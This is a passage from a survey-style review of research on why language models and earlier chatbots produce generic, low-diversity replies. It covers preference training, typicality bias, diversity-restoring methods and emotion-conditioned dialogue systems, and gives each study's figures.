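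Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested how one-sided training affects a model's range of views. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, each reflecting a different cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions after a small part of the first pass through the data. Reinforcement learning and DPO moved the models in the same direction. The models also became worse at arguing the other side when told to, and in the reinforcement learning and DPO runs this loss grew as the tie to the original model weakened. Because the training was deliberately one-sided, the experiment shows that such training can narrow a model's range of views, but not how much this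 has happened in commercial assistants, whose training mixes many goals.

### Judges who favour the familiar

The argument so far needs no bias in the judges. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that there is one, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so a rater choosing between two equally good answers may pick the more conventional one. Zhang and colleagues write this into the reward:

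reward = true quality + α × log(original probability of the reply) + noise

If α is above zero, a reply earns extra reward simply for being the kind of text the base model already finds probable. Putting this reward into the formula for the trained model gives

new probability ∝ (original probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature, except that the change is now in the model. With α and β both at 0.5, γ is 2, which matches a temperature of 0.5. If all nine replies in the earlier "I don't know" example are equally good, the stock phrase again rises from 20% to 33%. If β falls to 0.1, γ is 6 and the phrase rises to 89%.

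Random sampling brought the older chatbots' use of common words back to human levels, but after preference training, the probabilities it draws from are already concentrated on fewer options. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which a model answered 20 opinion questions as five different people, 50 times for each combination of question and person. In 57 of the 100 combinations, it gave the same answer all 50 times. A real person would also mostly repeat an opinion, but the same model gave one number 94% of the time when it was supposed to pick from 1 to 5 with equal chances.

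The formula may also explain why "I don't know" has become less common. Judges dislike unhelpful answers, which score low on the true-quality term. If the stock phrase scores one point below the others in the example, with α and β at 0.5, its share drops from 20% to about 6%. Sharpening then favours the most familiar of the remaining good answers, which for a question about famous books might be *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

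Typicality bias therefore resembles the older preference for safe replies, since both favour replies similar to what many people have written. But models now learn this preference from judgements as well as word counts. Even if a model had learned exactly how often people say everything, its replies would still become less varied if its judges preferred familiar ones.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same request and had equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both ±0.07.

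This evidence has two weaknesses. Equally correct answers can differ in quality, and a clear, well-organised answer may be both easier to predict and more helpful. The test also used the average log-probability per token, but the formula needs the log-probability of the whole reply, so the α of 0.57 cannot be used directly in the formula to predict how much a real model's range of replies will narrow.

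Models that act as judges do not clearly share the bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through each stage of training. The models' own stories became more predictable. Measured by a model from the other family, they were 7 to 9% less surprising per token in one case and 24 to 25% in the other. When the models were asked which of two stories was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. The test used only ten prompts, however, so growth of up to about five points remains possible for the most different pairs. Asking which story was "more creative" worked badly, as one judge then chose a story with its words in random order over the intact version 87% of the time.

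### Where the variety goes

The two mechanisms suggest that preference training should cause most of the narrowing. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) checked this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* using Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from summaries to stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

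Three training routes started from the same base model. In the "Think" route, supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked examples from only two other models. The "Instruct" route continued from the fine-tuned Think model with examples from a wider range of sources. "RL-Zero" skipped both fine-tuning and preference training and used only reinforcement learning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

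| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Preference training removed a good deal of variety in one training route and almost none in the other, where little was left to remove. Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety more in both routes. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but was much less accurate, solving 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 93% for the finished Think model.

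Other studies differ on how much each training stage reduces variety. Zhang and colleagues scored the variety of poems by Tulu 3, another open model. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training, which is close to the pattern of the Instruct route. In the stories that Nik Khah and Bahreini collected, nearly all the loss of surprise for an outside reader happened during supervised fine-tuning. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it, until the answers to 40 to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test all had the same meaning. The outcome seems to depend on how varied the fine-tuning examples were, so preference training is one of several causes of sameness.

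After training, the stories varied less in meaning even though their wording varied more. Karouzos and colleagues also computed the corrected distinct score, which Liu, Sabour and colleagues designed for dialogue. On story prompts, this score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think model, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By another measure, 16 stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 different ones, and 16 from the trained models to about 2.6. Someone who looked only at the wording score would conclude that training had made the stories far more diverse.

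Losing some of this variety was an improvement, because a base model's answers differ partly by being wrong in different ways. When Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers, 83% of the narrowing remained on an instruction-following test, 57 to 64% in mathematics, and less than 10% on one of the two coding tests. Stories have no correct answer, but a model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Training probably keeps producing narrower stories because each one is better on its own.

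### Fine-tuning copies the variety of its data

More supervised fine-tuning can make a model's output even less varied. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters write stories beginning "Once upon a time", and labelled features such as the main character's name and the setting. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. When the researchers fine-tuned models themselves, the better a model fitted the training examples, the less varied its stories became, and adding examples reduced variety further.

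Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that more data helps. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. For example, if people split evenly between two answers, two of them agree half the time. A model that gives one of those answers 90% of the time and the other 10% agrees with itself 82% of the time, for a ratio of 1.64.

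Skobelev and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on three large opinion surveys, telling each model which demographic group to answer for. Before fine-tuning, three of them had typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth started near 1, but its ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey after a little fine-tuning before falling back. Once fine-tuned on more than about 3,000 human answers, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. In a second test, on human solutions to programming problems, two models began too varied and two too uniform, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

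Their mathematics explains why the error can go either way. The expected match rate of a fitted model is the human rate plus three terms:

human rate + variance + squared bias + 2 × (human probabilities · bias)

Variance measures how much the model's probabilities change from one training run to another, and bias is the average error in each probability. The first two terms can only make a model's replies less varied. The last term multiplies each answer's human probability by its error and sums the results, so it is negative when the model gives too little probability to the answers people commonly choose. A model that starts with its probability spread evenly makes this error, and with little data its replies can end up too varied. The gap in match rates is at most the square root of the model's excess loss, which is its prediction loss minus the lowest achievable loss. For example, an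 excess loss of 0.01 limits the gap to 0.1.

The two findings are consistent because the training data differed. Springer and colleagues trained on instruction data with a limited range of answers, and Skobelev and colleagues trained on the answers of thousands of different people. In both cases, the variety of the model's answers moved towards that of its training examples. This supports the older idea that maximum-likelihood training reproduces the habits of its source, good or bad. However, Skobelev and colleagues did not test conversation, and preference training is designed to move a model away from human frequencies, so their result does not carry over to that stage.

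### One reply, several replies, many messages

Much of the apparent disagreement about whether current models are varied comes from measuring different things, and the same model can show both results. Kendro and colleagues found more variety within single model-written essays than in human writing. Karouzos and colleagues, Springer and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues compared several answers to the same message and found much less variety than in base models.

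The older research on generic replies studied a third case, replies to different messages. Distinct scores for early chatbots typically came from one reply to each of thousands of messages. A model that always recommends *To Kill a Mockingbird* when asked for a famous book, and always names the Nile when asked for a river, would do well on this test. Users would notice the repetition only if they asked the same question twice or compared answers with another user.

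Evidence on this third case is thin and mixed. According to Skobelev and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety across prompts as well as within them when models wrote summaries, but made no meaningful difference when they followed general instructions. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring tales of lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. This shows how a small set of examples can influence the replies many users receive.

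Measures of wording can also give conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues had models play the person being asked for a donation in 200 charity conversations. With ordinary prompting, the models' replies had lower distinct scores than people's. In the patient study, however, all ten models used a more varied vocabulary than the actors. This may be because distinct scores fall as text gets longer, and the patient study used measures that try to correct for length.

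### Asking for several replies at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, called Verbalized Sampling. The user asks the model for several replies, typically five, such as five jokes about coffee, along with the probability of each. The researchers reason that a narrowed model still returns its most typical response, but when the request is for a distribution, that response is a spread of answers. When they had Claude 4 Sonnet list US states with probabilities, the states came up about as often as they do in a large sample of web text. Direct requests for a state mostly produced California and Texas.

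The method raised variety of meaning in poems, stories and jokes to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of direct prompting. On Tulu 3 after preference training, it brought poems back to about two-thirds of the base model's variety, compared with 24% for direct prompting. Human raters also saw a difference. They scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Several at once | Several with probabilities |
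|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for several in one go, and the probabilities added little. For poems and stories, most of the gain came from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on simple questions with many right answers, asking for answers with probabilities was about as good as plainly asking for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2% with the probabilities, while Llama 8B covered 92.4% and 93.8%.

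A conversation needs one reply per turn, so Zhang and colleagues drew one of the model's candidates at each turn of the charity conversations. Distinct scores, which measure variety, rose and approached the human level, and the amounts donated were closer to what people had given. The wording was still more complex than people's. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did well on the same task after fine-tuning on real conversations.

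The method generates roughly five times as much text because it writes five candidates for each turn. The basic version also lowered the quality of creative writing, most of all in smaller models. Versions that had the model reason first, or continue over several rounds, avoided this loss in larger models and sometimes improved quality. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories at once made instruction-tuned models more varied, but never as varied as their base models.

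### Rewarding variety in training

*Forty Shades of Blue* describes a method called MoDA that changes the training itself. It gives the model one of six numbered roles ("You are role 3") and trains it to answer the same request differently in each role. Each answer earns a reward for quality. If its quality passes a threshold based on what the original model could do, it also earns a reward for differing from the most similar of the other five answers. Without such a check, models can collect the reward for variety by switching languages or padding their answers.

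The table compares versions of Qwen3-8B with its reasoning step turned off. DivPO and DARLING are earlier methods that also reward variety. DARLING appears twice because it was trained on two sets of prompts. Variety is the average distance in meaning between answers on four creative and scientific tasks, and accuracy is the average over seven general tests.

| Version | Variety | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
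| Original | 0.164 | 62.9 |
| DARLING, mixed prompts | 0.312 | 57.9 |
| DARLING, chat prompts | 0.229 | 62.7 |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 66.2 |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 73.2 |

MoDA improved both variety and quality, but not on every task. When the model had to propose a title and summary for a future scientific paper, variety rose only slightly, from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96. With reasoning turned on, variety quadrupled overall, but quality on a creative benchmark fell from 4.90 to 3.39. A version trained only for variety lost almost all its accuracy when it answered in roles.

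The trained model's answers to the question about a famous book show the limits of a distance score. Across the six roles, the model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* and five new titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Great Gatsby*. That is more variety than before, but four of the six titles contain "night", and *The Night Fire*, a recent crime novel, is an odd choice for a book that often appears in top lists.

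Springer and colleagues intervene earlier, by labeling pretraining documents with short descriptions of their topic and content so that the model learns to choose a description before it writes. Fine-tuning then teaches it to write well from a given description without changing how it chooses one. On the story test, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap to its base model. Developers have to add the labels during pretraining, so the method cannot fix an existing model.

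Changing a trained model's weights or internal signals has brought smaller gains. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested six models on a task that asks for words as unrelated to each other as possible, and found that each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent words in all three model families. On tasks with longer answers, these changes reduced repetition by about 2 to 7%.

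Dierking and colleagues propose that developers decide how often each view should appear in a model's answers and train towards that mix. In their experiment, this improved the reward on one value and moved the spread of views on another closer to the target. But someone has to choose the target, which is hard for a casual message with many good replies. MoDA leaves the choice to the user, who can specify a role number. Without one, the model gives a single ordinary answer, which suits a question about Einstein's birthday but doesn't help someone who asks once for a good book.

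## The case that emotion conditioning makes replies less generic

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers tried giving chatbots an emotion, such as happiness or anger, along with each message. The chatbot had to write a reply that expressed that emotion. Most of these researchers wanted chatbots that seemed more human, but several also expected the replies to be less dull. MoDA uses a similar method, adding a role number to the request to get different answers from a language model.

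Their main argument builds on the view that a message allows too many good replies. Naming an emotion rules many of them out, so the model no longer has to fall back on the phrase they have in common. Bayes' theorem shows how this could work:

p(reply | message, emotion) = p(reply | message) × p(emotion | message, reply) / p(emotion | message)

The denominator is the same for every reply, so a reply ranks high only if it is probable after the message and likely to express the emotion. In the earlier example, "I don't know" is twice as common as each of eight specific replies. Suppose that two of the specific replies are happy and that "I don't know" never is. A perfect model asked for a happy reply would give each of those two a probability of 0.5 and "I don't know" a probability of zero, so even greedy decoding would return a specific reply.

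A second argument is that emotional replies should have a richer vocabulary, because emotion words such as "lovely" and "awesome" are rarer than neutral ones such as "person" and "day". *Emotion-aware Chat Machine* (2021) uses distinct scores as an indirect measure of emotional variety, on the grounds that replies with diverse emotions should "in principle" contain more varied words.

The first argument fails if each emotion has its own stock phrase, a problem Shen and Feng (2020) point out in *CDL*. In their examples, a chatbot told to express disgust answers two unrelated messages with "You are so bad", and one told to be happy answers a birthday greeting with "Haha, you too". Suppose 10 of 100 people answer a message happily, three with "Haha" and seven each with a different remark. Asking for happiness raises the probability of "Haha" from 0.03 to 0.3, but "Haha" is still three times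 as probable as any other happy reply.

### How the Emotional Chatting Machine works

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Emotional Chatting Machine*, built the chatbot that most later work on emotion uses for comparison. They had no large collection of conversations with emotion labels, so they made one. They trained classifiers on 23,105 hand-labelled sentences from Weibo, a Chinese social network. They dropped fear and surprise, which were rare, and kept anger, disgust, happiness, liking, sadness and "other". The best classifier chose the right label for 62.3% of test sentences, and they used it to label about 4.4 million replies to 218,000 Weibo posts.

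Unlike messages in the Douban and DailyDialog data, each post had many replies, 20 on average. But the labels were unreliable and unevenly spread, with 31% of replies labeled "other" and only 5% labeled anger.

The chatbot is a sequence-to-sequence model with three additions. The simplest is an emotion vector, a list of 100 numbers learned in training for each emotion. At every step, the decoder receives the vector for the requested emotion, the previous word and a summary of the message.

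The vector stays the same from the first word to the last, which could make the model force emotion into a sentence at the cost of its grammar. Zhou and colleagues therefore added an internal memory that runs down as the reply expresses the emotion. It holds 256 numbers for each emotion. At every step, a "read gate" sets how much of the memory the decoder uses, and a "write gate" sets how much of it remains:

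memory at the next step = write gate × memory now

The gate values lie between 0 and 1, so the memory can only shrink. If the write gate stayed at 0.7, 17% of the memory would remain after five words and 3% after ten. Training penalises any memory left when the reply ends, which teaches the model to finish expressing the emotion by then.

The third addition, the external memory, separates emotion words from ordinary ones. The model computes one set of probabilities over the emotion words and another over the ordinary words, and a selector, α, divides the total between them:

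α = sigmoid(v · s)

p(ordinary word) = (1 − α) × probability among ordinary words

p(emotion word) = α × probability among emotion words

Here s is the decoder's current state, v is a list of learned weights, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose α, the share of probability the selector sets aside for emotion words, is 0.3. If "lovely" has a probability of 0.2 among the emotion words, its final probability is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If "person" has a probability of 0.05 among the ordinary words, its final probability is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. In a plain model, "lovely" would compete directly with every common word. Training raises α wherever the person in the data used an emotion word.

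### Its replies and its results

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the chatbot with its replies to the message "Worst day ever. I arrived late because of the traffic." The table gives the replies in English.

| Requested emotion | Reply |
|---|---|
| None (plain model) | You were late. |
| Liking | I am always here to support you. |
| Happiness | Keep smiling! Things will get better. |
| Sadness | It's depressing. |
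| Disgust | Sometimes life just sucks. |
| Anger | The traffic is too bad! |

The emotional replies are more sympathetic, but most are not more specific. Only the angry one mentions the traffic, and the other four would suit almost any bad news. The plain model's reply is cold and short but specific to the message.

In a second, less favorable example, a post describes someone who laughed to tears on learning the truth. Asked for an angry reply, the chatbot gave a generic one, "What do you mean? I don't understand." Zhou and colleagues attribute such failures to a shortage of angry replies to happy posts or to the classifier's errors.

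For the main test, three people rated each system's 1,200 replies to 200 posts. They scored content from 0 to 2, based on whether the reply was appropriate, natural and something a person might have written. They scored emotion 1 if the reply expressed the requested emotion and 0 otherwise. They also said which of two systems' replies they preferred.

| System | Content (0–2) | Emotion (0–1) | Full marks on both (%) | Preferred to plain model (%) |
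|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 1.255 | 0.152 | 9.0 | – |
| Emotion vector only | 1.256 | 0.363 | 22.8 | 60.2 |
| Emotional Chatting Machine | 1.299 | 0.424 | 27.2 | 61.4 |

The large gain was in emotion, while content rose by only 0.044 on a two-point scale. The plain model's emotion score is about what a system would get by ignoring the requested emotion, since it would match one of six emotions by chance about one time in six. A generic reply could earn full marks for content, because "I'm sorry to hear that" is an appropriate and natural answer to most bad news. Against the plain model, the emotion vector alone won almost as many comparisons as the full machine, although the full machine beat the vector-only version 56.9% to 43.1%.

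The gains were uneven. The machine scored about 0.7 on emotion for liking and happiness, but only 0.217 for anger and 0.193 for disgust. It also scored lower than the plain model on content for both anger (0.980 against 1.223) and disgust (1.233 against 1.285). Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results for these two emotions to a lack of training data. That explanation fits anger, the rarest label, but not disgust, which had more than twice as many replies as happiness.

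Perplexity gives a rough idea of how far an emotion narrows the choice of replies. It fell from 68.0 for the plain model to 62.5 with the emotion vector, and to 65.9 for the full machine. If the whole drop to 62.5 came from knowing the emotion, that would narrow the choice of a ten-word reply by a factor of about 2.3. Six labels can narrow the choice at most sixfold on average. For example, if a message has 600 equally likely replies, spread evenly over six emotions, naming the emotion still leaves 100.

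### What the comparison could not show

Zhou and colleagues did not measure the length or diversity of the replies. They write that users found the machine's "diverse emotional responses" more attractive than the plain model's generic ones, but the preference test cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of emotion.

They also report that an emotion vector on its own produces vague expressions made up of common words, in which the emotion is hard to perceive. The external memory was meant to correct this. But people wrote the replies in their dataset, and 73.7% of the emotional ones use such vague expressions. A model that learned from these people accurately would therefore also express most emotions in common words, which weakens the argument about rare words.

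The way they collected the replies is also a problem. They needed six replies to each post from every system, so they asked the emotional systems for one reply per emotion and took the plain model's six most probable replies from beam search. Top beam search results tend to be near-copies, like the "I don't know." and "I don't know!" at the top of the list for "What is your name?". The emotional systems' six replies differed because each was generated for a different emotion.

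A chatbot that had learned exactly one sentence for each of six emotions would give six different replies to every post, and they would look varied beside six versions of "I don't know". But its 1,200 replies to 200 posts would contain only six different sentences, and judges who look at one post at a time would not notice. To test for genericness, researchers would have to fix the emotion, collect the replies to many posts, and count how often the same reply recurs. They would also have to give the model without emotion conditioning a comparable chance to vary, for instance by sampling its replies.

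### An emotion as one more word

Huang, Zaïane and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Dialogue Generation with Expressed Emotions*, tried a much simpler design. Two versions left the network unchanged and added a token for one of nine emotions, either before or after the message. Google's multilingual translation system selects the output language the same way. A third version fed an emotion vector to the decoder at every step, as in the Emotional Chatting Machine.

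They trained on 11.3 million lines of film subtitles. Their emotion classifier found the requested emotion in 76.7% of replies with the token before the message, 75.9% with the token after it, and 78.5% with the vector. One extra token was therefore nearly as good as a vector at every step. (The same classifier had labelled the training data, so these figures count some of its mistakes as successes.)

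Huang and colleagues did not measure the diversity of replies and say they were not trying to increase it. They also admit that the chatbot learned stock replies for particular emotions. It tended to express anger by saying it would be back in a minute, its fearful replies often contained the word "gun", and its sad ones often began with "I don't want". They attribute this to the film data. Every training line had at least six words, so the chatbot had no very short replies to imitate for any emotion.

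In a follow-up, *Generating Responses Expressing Emotion in an Open-domain Dialogue System* (Huang and Zaïane, 2018) compared seven ways of supplying the emotion. The average match with the requested emotion ranged only from 74.0% to 78.2%, but the number of extra parameters ranged from none for a token to 150 million for a separate output layer per emotion. The paper again did not address diversity.

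*Affect-Driven Dialog Generation* (2019) casts more doubt on using a single emotion token, and suggests that the model treats it as just another word among twenty. The paper reports more varied replies from methods that influence the choice of each word.

### Emotional ratings for every word

Asghar, Poupart and colleagues (2017), in *Affective Neural Response Generation*, did not specify an emotion because they thought it unrealistic to expect one as input. They used a dictionary in which more than 1,800 people had rated 13,915 English words from 1 to 9 on pleasantness, intensity and power. "Bored" scores 2.95, 3.65 and 4.96, while "ecstatic" scores 6.45, 6.95 and 5.63. Words missing from the dictionary, such as "the" and most names, get neutral scores of 5, 1 and 5.

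They added these three numbers to the description of each word that the network receives. They also changed the loss for each word to encourage emotional language, so as to avoid replies such as "yes" and "I don't know":

loss = −(1 − λ) × log p(word) − λ × p(word) × distance from neutral

The distance is between the word's three ratings and the neutral ratings, and λ was 0.5. "Ecstatic" is 6.2 from neutral and "bored" is 3.4, so the loss rewards the model more for giving "ecstatic" a high probability. But "granny", which hardly expresses an emotion, is still 1.6 from neutral. Neutral words have the lowest possible intensity, so nearly every word in the dictionary gets some reward. The loss therefore favours content words over grammatical ones, and some of its effect may have little to do with emotion.

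Five judges rated the replies that versions of a model trained on film dialogue gave to 100 test messages. On a scale of 0 to 2, naturalness rose from 0.69 for the plain model to 1.05 with the emotional ratings as input, and to 0.95 with the new loss alone. Emotional appropriateness rose from 0.41 to 1.01 with the ratings and to 0.71 with the new loss. The emotional replies did not always make sense. When given "I wish I was a billionaire", the plain model answered "Um, you know", the version with the new loss answered "It's suicide!", and the version with every addition answered "Would it change you?".

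Asghar and colleagues also changed the decoding, and for this change they did measure variety. Their beam search favours candidate replies that differ from one another in emotion. Three judges looked at the top three replies to each message, rated their variety from 0 to 3, and counted how many were emotionally appropriate.

| Decoding | Variety of sentence structure | Variety of emotion | Appropriate replies (of 3) |
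|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 1.23 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Diverse beam search, no emotion | 1.47 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Emotion compared word by word | 1.51 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Emotion compared over the sentence | 1.45 | 1.31 | 1.33 |

The emotional methods clearly produced a wider range of feelings. They varied sentence structure more than ordinary beam search did, but no more than a diverse search that ignored emotion. The ratings compare several replies to one message, so they can't show whether the chatbot gave the same answer to different messages.

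### Building the reply around emotion words

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Responses with a Specific Emotion in Dialog*, noticed that people often convey emotion without emotion words. For example, "You must feel walking on air" expresses joy through an unusual combination of neutral words. Their chatbot, EmoDS, can express emotion with or without such words.

To express emotion explicitly, EmoDS uses a list of 200 words per emotion. At each step, a method called lexicon attention weighs every word on the list by how well it fits the message and the reply so far, then passes the weighted average to the decoder. A selector then divides the probability between emotion words and ordinary words, as in the Emotional Chatting Machine. For implicit emotion, a classifier checks during training whether the reply as a whole expresses the requested feeling. To generate a reply, EmoDS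 starts 20 candidates, each with a different first word, completes each one greedily, and returns the one with the highest emotion score.

Song and colleagues reported distinct scores for the complete system and for versions with one part replaced or removed:

| System | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.0038 | 0.0120 |
| Emotion vector only | 0.0054 | 0.0484 |
| EmoDS, ordinary beam search | 0.0051 | 0.0467 |
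| EmoDS, no classifier | 0.0053 | 0.0670 |
| EmoDS, word list from another source | 0.0053 | 0.0659 |
| EmoDS, complete | 0.0113 | 0.0867 |

The second row is some of the best evidence that emotion conditioning itself makes replies less alike. Adding an emotion vector to the plain model quadrupled distinct-2, but Song and colleagues did not report reply lengths, and shorter replies alone would raise the score.

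Much of the further gain in variety depended on decoding. With ordinary beam search, EmoDS was no more varied than the model with only an emotion vector. Its own decoding method forces candidate replies to start with different words, which would also help a chatbot with no emotion input, since so many dull replies start with "I". But removing the classifier or changing the word list cut distinct-1 by about as much as switching to ordinary beam search, so the gain seems to depend on all three parts together.

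Human raters gave the plain model and EmoDS similar scores for content (1.243 and 1.269), but EmoDS scored higher for emotion (0.608, against 0.216 for the plain model). Judges preferred EmoDS to the plain model in 69.3% of comparisons, but Song and colleagues also compared one EmoDS reply per emotion with the plain model's top six replies.

Li and Sun (2018), in *A Syntactically Constrained Bidirectional-Asynchronous Approach for Emotional Conversation Generation*, start the reply from an emotion word. One network predicts a suitable emotion word from the message, another predicts a topic word, and the decoder writes the rest of the sentence around them. Generation therefore does not have to start from a common opening word such as "I".

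Their experiment compares replies built from an emotion word with replies built from a topic word. The plain model scored 0.086 on distinct-1 and 0.212 on distinct-2. Starting from a topic word raised these scores to 0.135 and 0.343, and starting from an emotion word raised them to 0.146 and 0.364. Emotion helped slightly more than topic, but most of the gain came from having any word to build on, as in the keyword system of Mou and colleagues. The full system, which used both words and a new decoder, reached 0.218 on distinct-1 and 0.582 on distinct-2.

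Li and Sun's human ratings come closer than most to measuring genericness. Four annotators scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how logically it followed from the message, and could not give full marks to very short or recurring replies such as "Me too". The plain model scored 0.776, a system using a single keyword scored 1.063, and the full system scored 1.123. Emotion words did not always prevent a dull reply. For the message "We can also leave here now", the full system selected sadness and replied "What a pity", which Li and Sun attribute to an uninformative topic word.

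### A random choice before the first word

Another group of designs gives the decoder a latent variable, a list of random numbers drawn before it writes the first word. During training, one network takes the person's actual reply as input and produces numbers that help the decoder reconstruct it. A second network learns to predict suitable numbers without the reply, and it replaces the first when the chatbot is in use. Different draws lead to different replies, so the model can start on any of many good answers instead of defaulting to a common opening.

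*MojiTalk* (Zhou and Wang, 2017) used emoji as emotion labels. Its training data was about 597,000 Twitter exchanges in which the reply contained one of 64 common emoji. The simplest model received the emoji as an input but had no latent variable. Its replies were still generic, and all of its printed examples begin with "I'm".

The simple model had a distinct-1 of 0.0061, compared with 0.0353 for people. The latent variable raised it to 0.0191, and a further stage of training that rewarded replies for matching the emoji lowered it to 0.0160. Zhou and Wang did not test a model without emoji, so the experiment can't show how much the emoji helped. But a fine-grained emotion label was not enough to make replies as varied as people's, and training harder for emotion reduced variety somewhat. Judges thought the latent-variable model's replies fitted the emoji better than the simple model's (48.4%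 against 26.2%, with the rest tied), but rated the two about equally as answers to the original tweet (42.4% and 43.0%).

Ruan and Ling (2021), in *Emotion-Regularized Conditional Variational Autoencoder for Emotional Response Generation*, trained a small extra network to recover the emotion label from the latent variable, a set of random numbers, so these numbers had to encode the emotion as well as the content. They built their models on BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and tested them on Weibo posts. Each system generated several replies per post and returned the one with the best combined score for relevance and emotion.

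| System | Emotion matched (%) | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Unique replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion token, no latent variable | 92.0 | 0.070 | 0.311 | 80.4 |
| Latent variable, emotion as a separate input | 84.3 | 0.081 | 0.421 | 97.2 |
| Latent variable tied to emotion | 97.9 | 0.083 | 0.419 | 97.2 |
| The same without the tie | 31.4 | 0.082 | 0.441 | 99.1 |

The last two rows show the effect of the tie. Without it, the chatbot expressed the requested emotion less than a third of the time, but its replies were just as varied and slightly more relevant by an automatic score, so the variety came from the latent variable and the tie controlled the tone. BERT with the emotion token already gave 80.4% unique replies, compared with only about a quarter for Ruan and Ling's versions of the Emotional Chatting Machine and EmoDS, which had no pretrained language model.

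### Emotion and reply length

These experiments provide little evidence about short replies because researchers seldom reported length. Ide and Kawahara (2021) did report it in *Multi-Task Learning of Generation and Classification for Emotion-Aware Dialogue Response Generation*, but they tested a looser use of emotion, in which the model never received an emotion to express. They trained BART, another pretrained model, to write replies to DailyDialog messages and to recognise emotions in separate collections of sentences.

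Training on six-way emotion recognition did not change the average reply length of 14.12 words, and it raised distinct-1 only from 0.0587 to 0.0593. Raters scored 100 replies on a scale of 1 to 5. Relevance rose from 3.55 to 3.96, but informativeness barely changed, from 3.63 to 3.62. The best version added a second task, telling positive sentences from negative ones, and gave both emotion tasks half the weight. It scored 4.01 on informativeness, and its replies averaged 14.15 words.

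## The case that emotion conditioning changes the tone, not the genericness

An emotion label can make a chatbot sound happier or angrier without making its replies any less generic. To separate the two effects, researchers have to measure variety as well as emotion, and compare emotional chatbots with methods that aim to reduce dull replies without using emotion. Colombo, Witon and colleagues did both in *Affect-Driven Dialog Generation*.

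They trained a plain sequence-to-sequence model, the Emotional Chatting Machine and several designs of their own on film dialogue and on 2.5 million lines of film subtitles. They also tested the plain model with reverse MMI, which ignores emotion and re-ranks candidate replies by how well they predict the message. The "emotion loss" and "emotion mixture" in the table are two of their designs that act on individual words.

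| System | Film dialogue, distinct-1 | Film dialogue, distinct-2 | Subtitles, distinct-1 | Subtitles, distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.0305 | 0.1402 | 0.0175 | 0.1205 |
| Emotional Chatting Machine | 0.0310 | 0.1412 | 0.0180 | 0.1263 |
| Emotion vector before the message | 0.0272 | 0.1331 | 0.0170 | 0.1100 |
| Emotion vector at every decoder step | 0.0303 | 0.1502 | 0.0189 | 0.1231 |
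| Emotion loss | 0.0316 | 0.1480 | 0.0175 | 0.1235 |
| Emotion mixture | 0.0310 | 0.1400 | 0.0195 | 0.1302 |
| Emotion loss and mixture | 0.0342 | 0.1530 | 0.0198 | 0.1300 |
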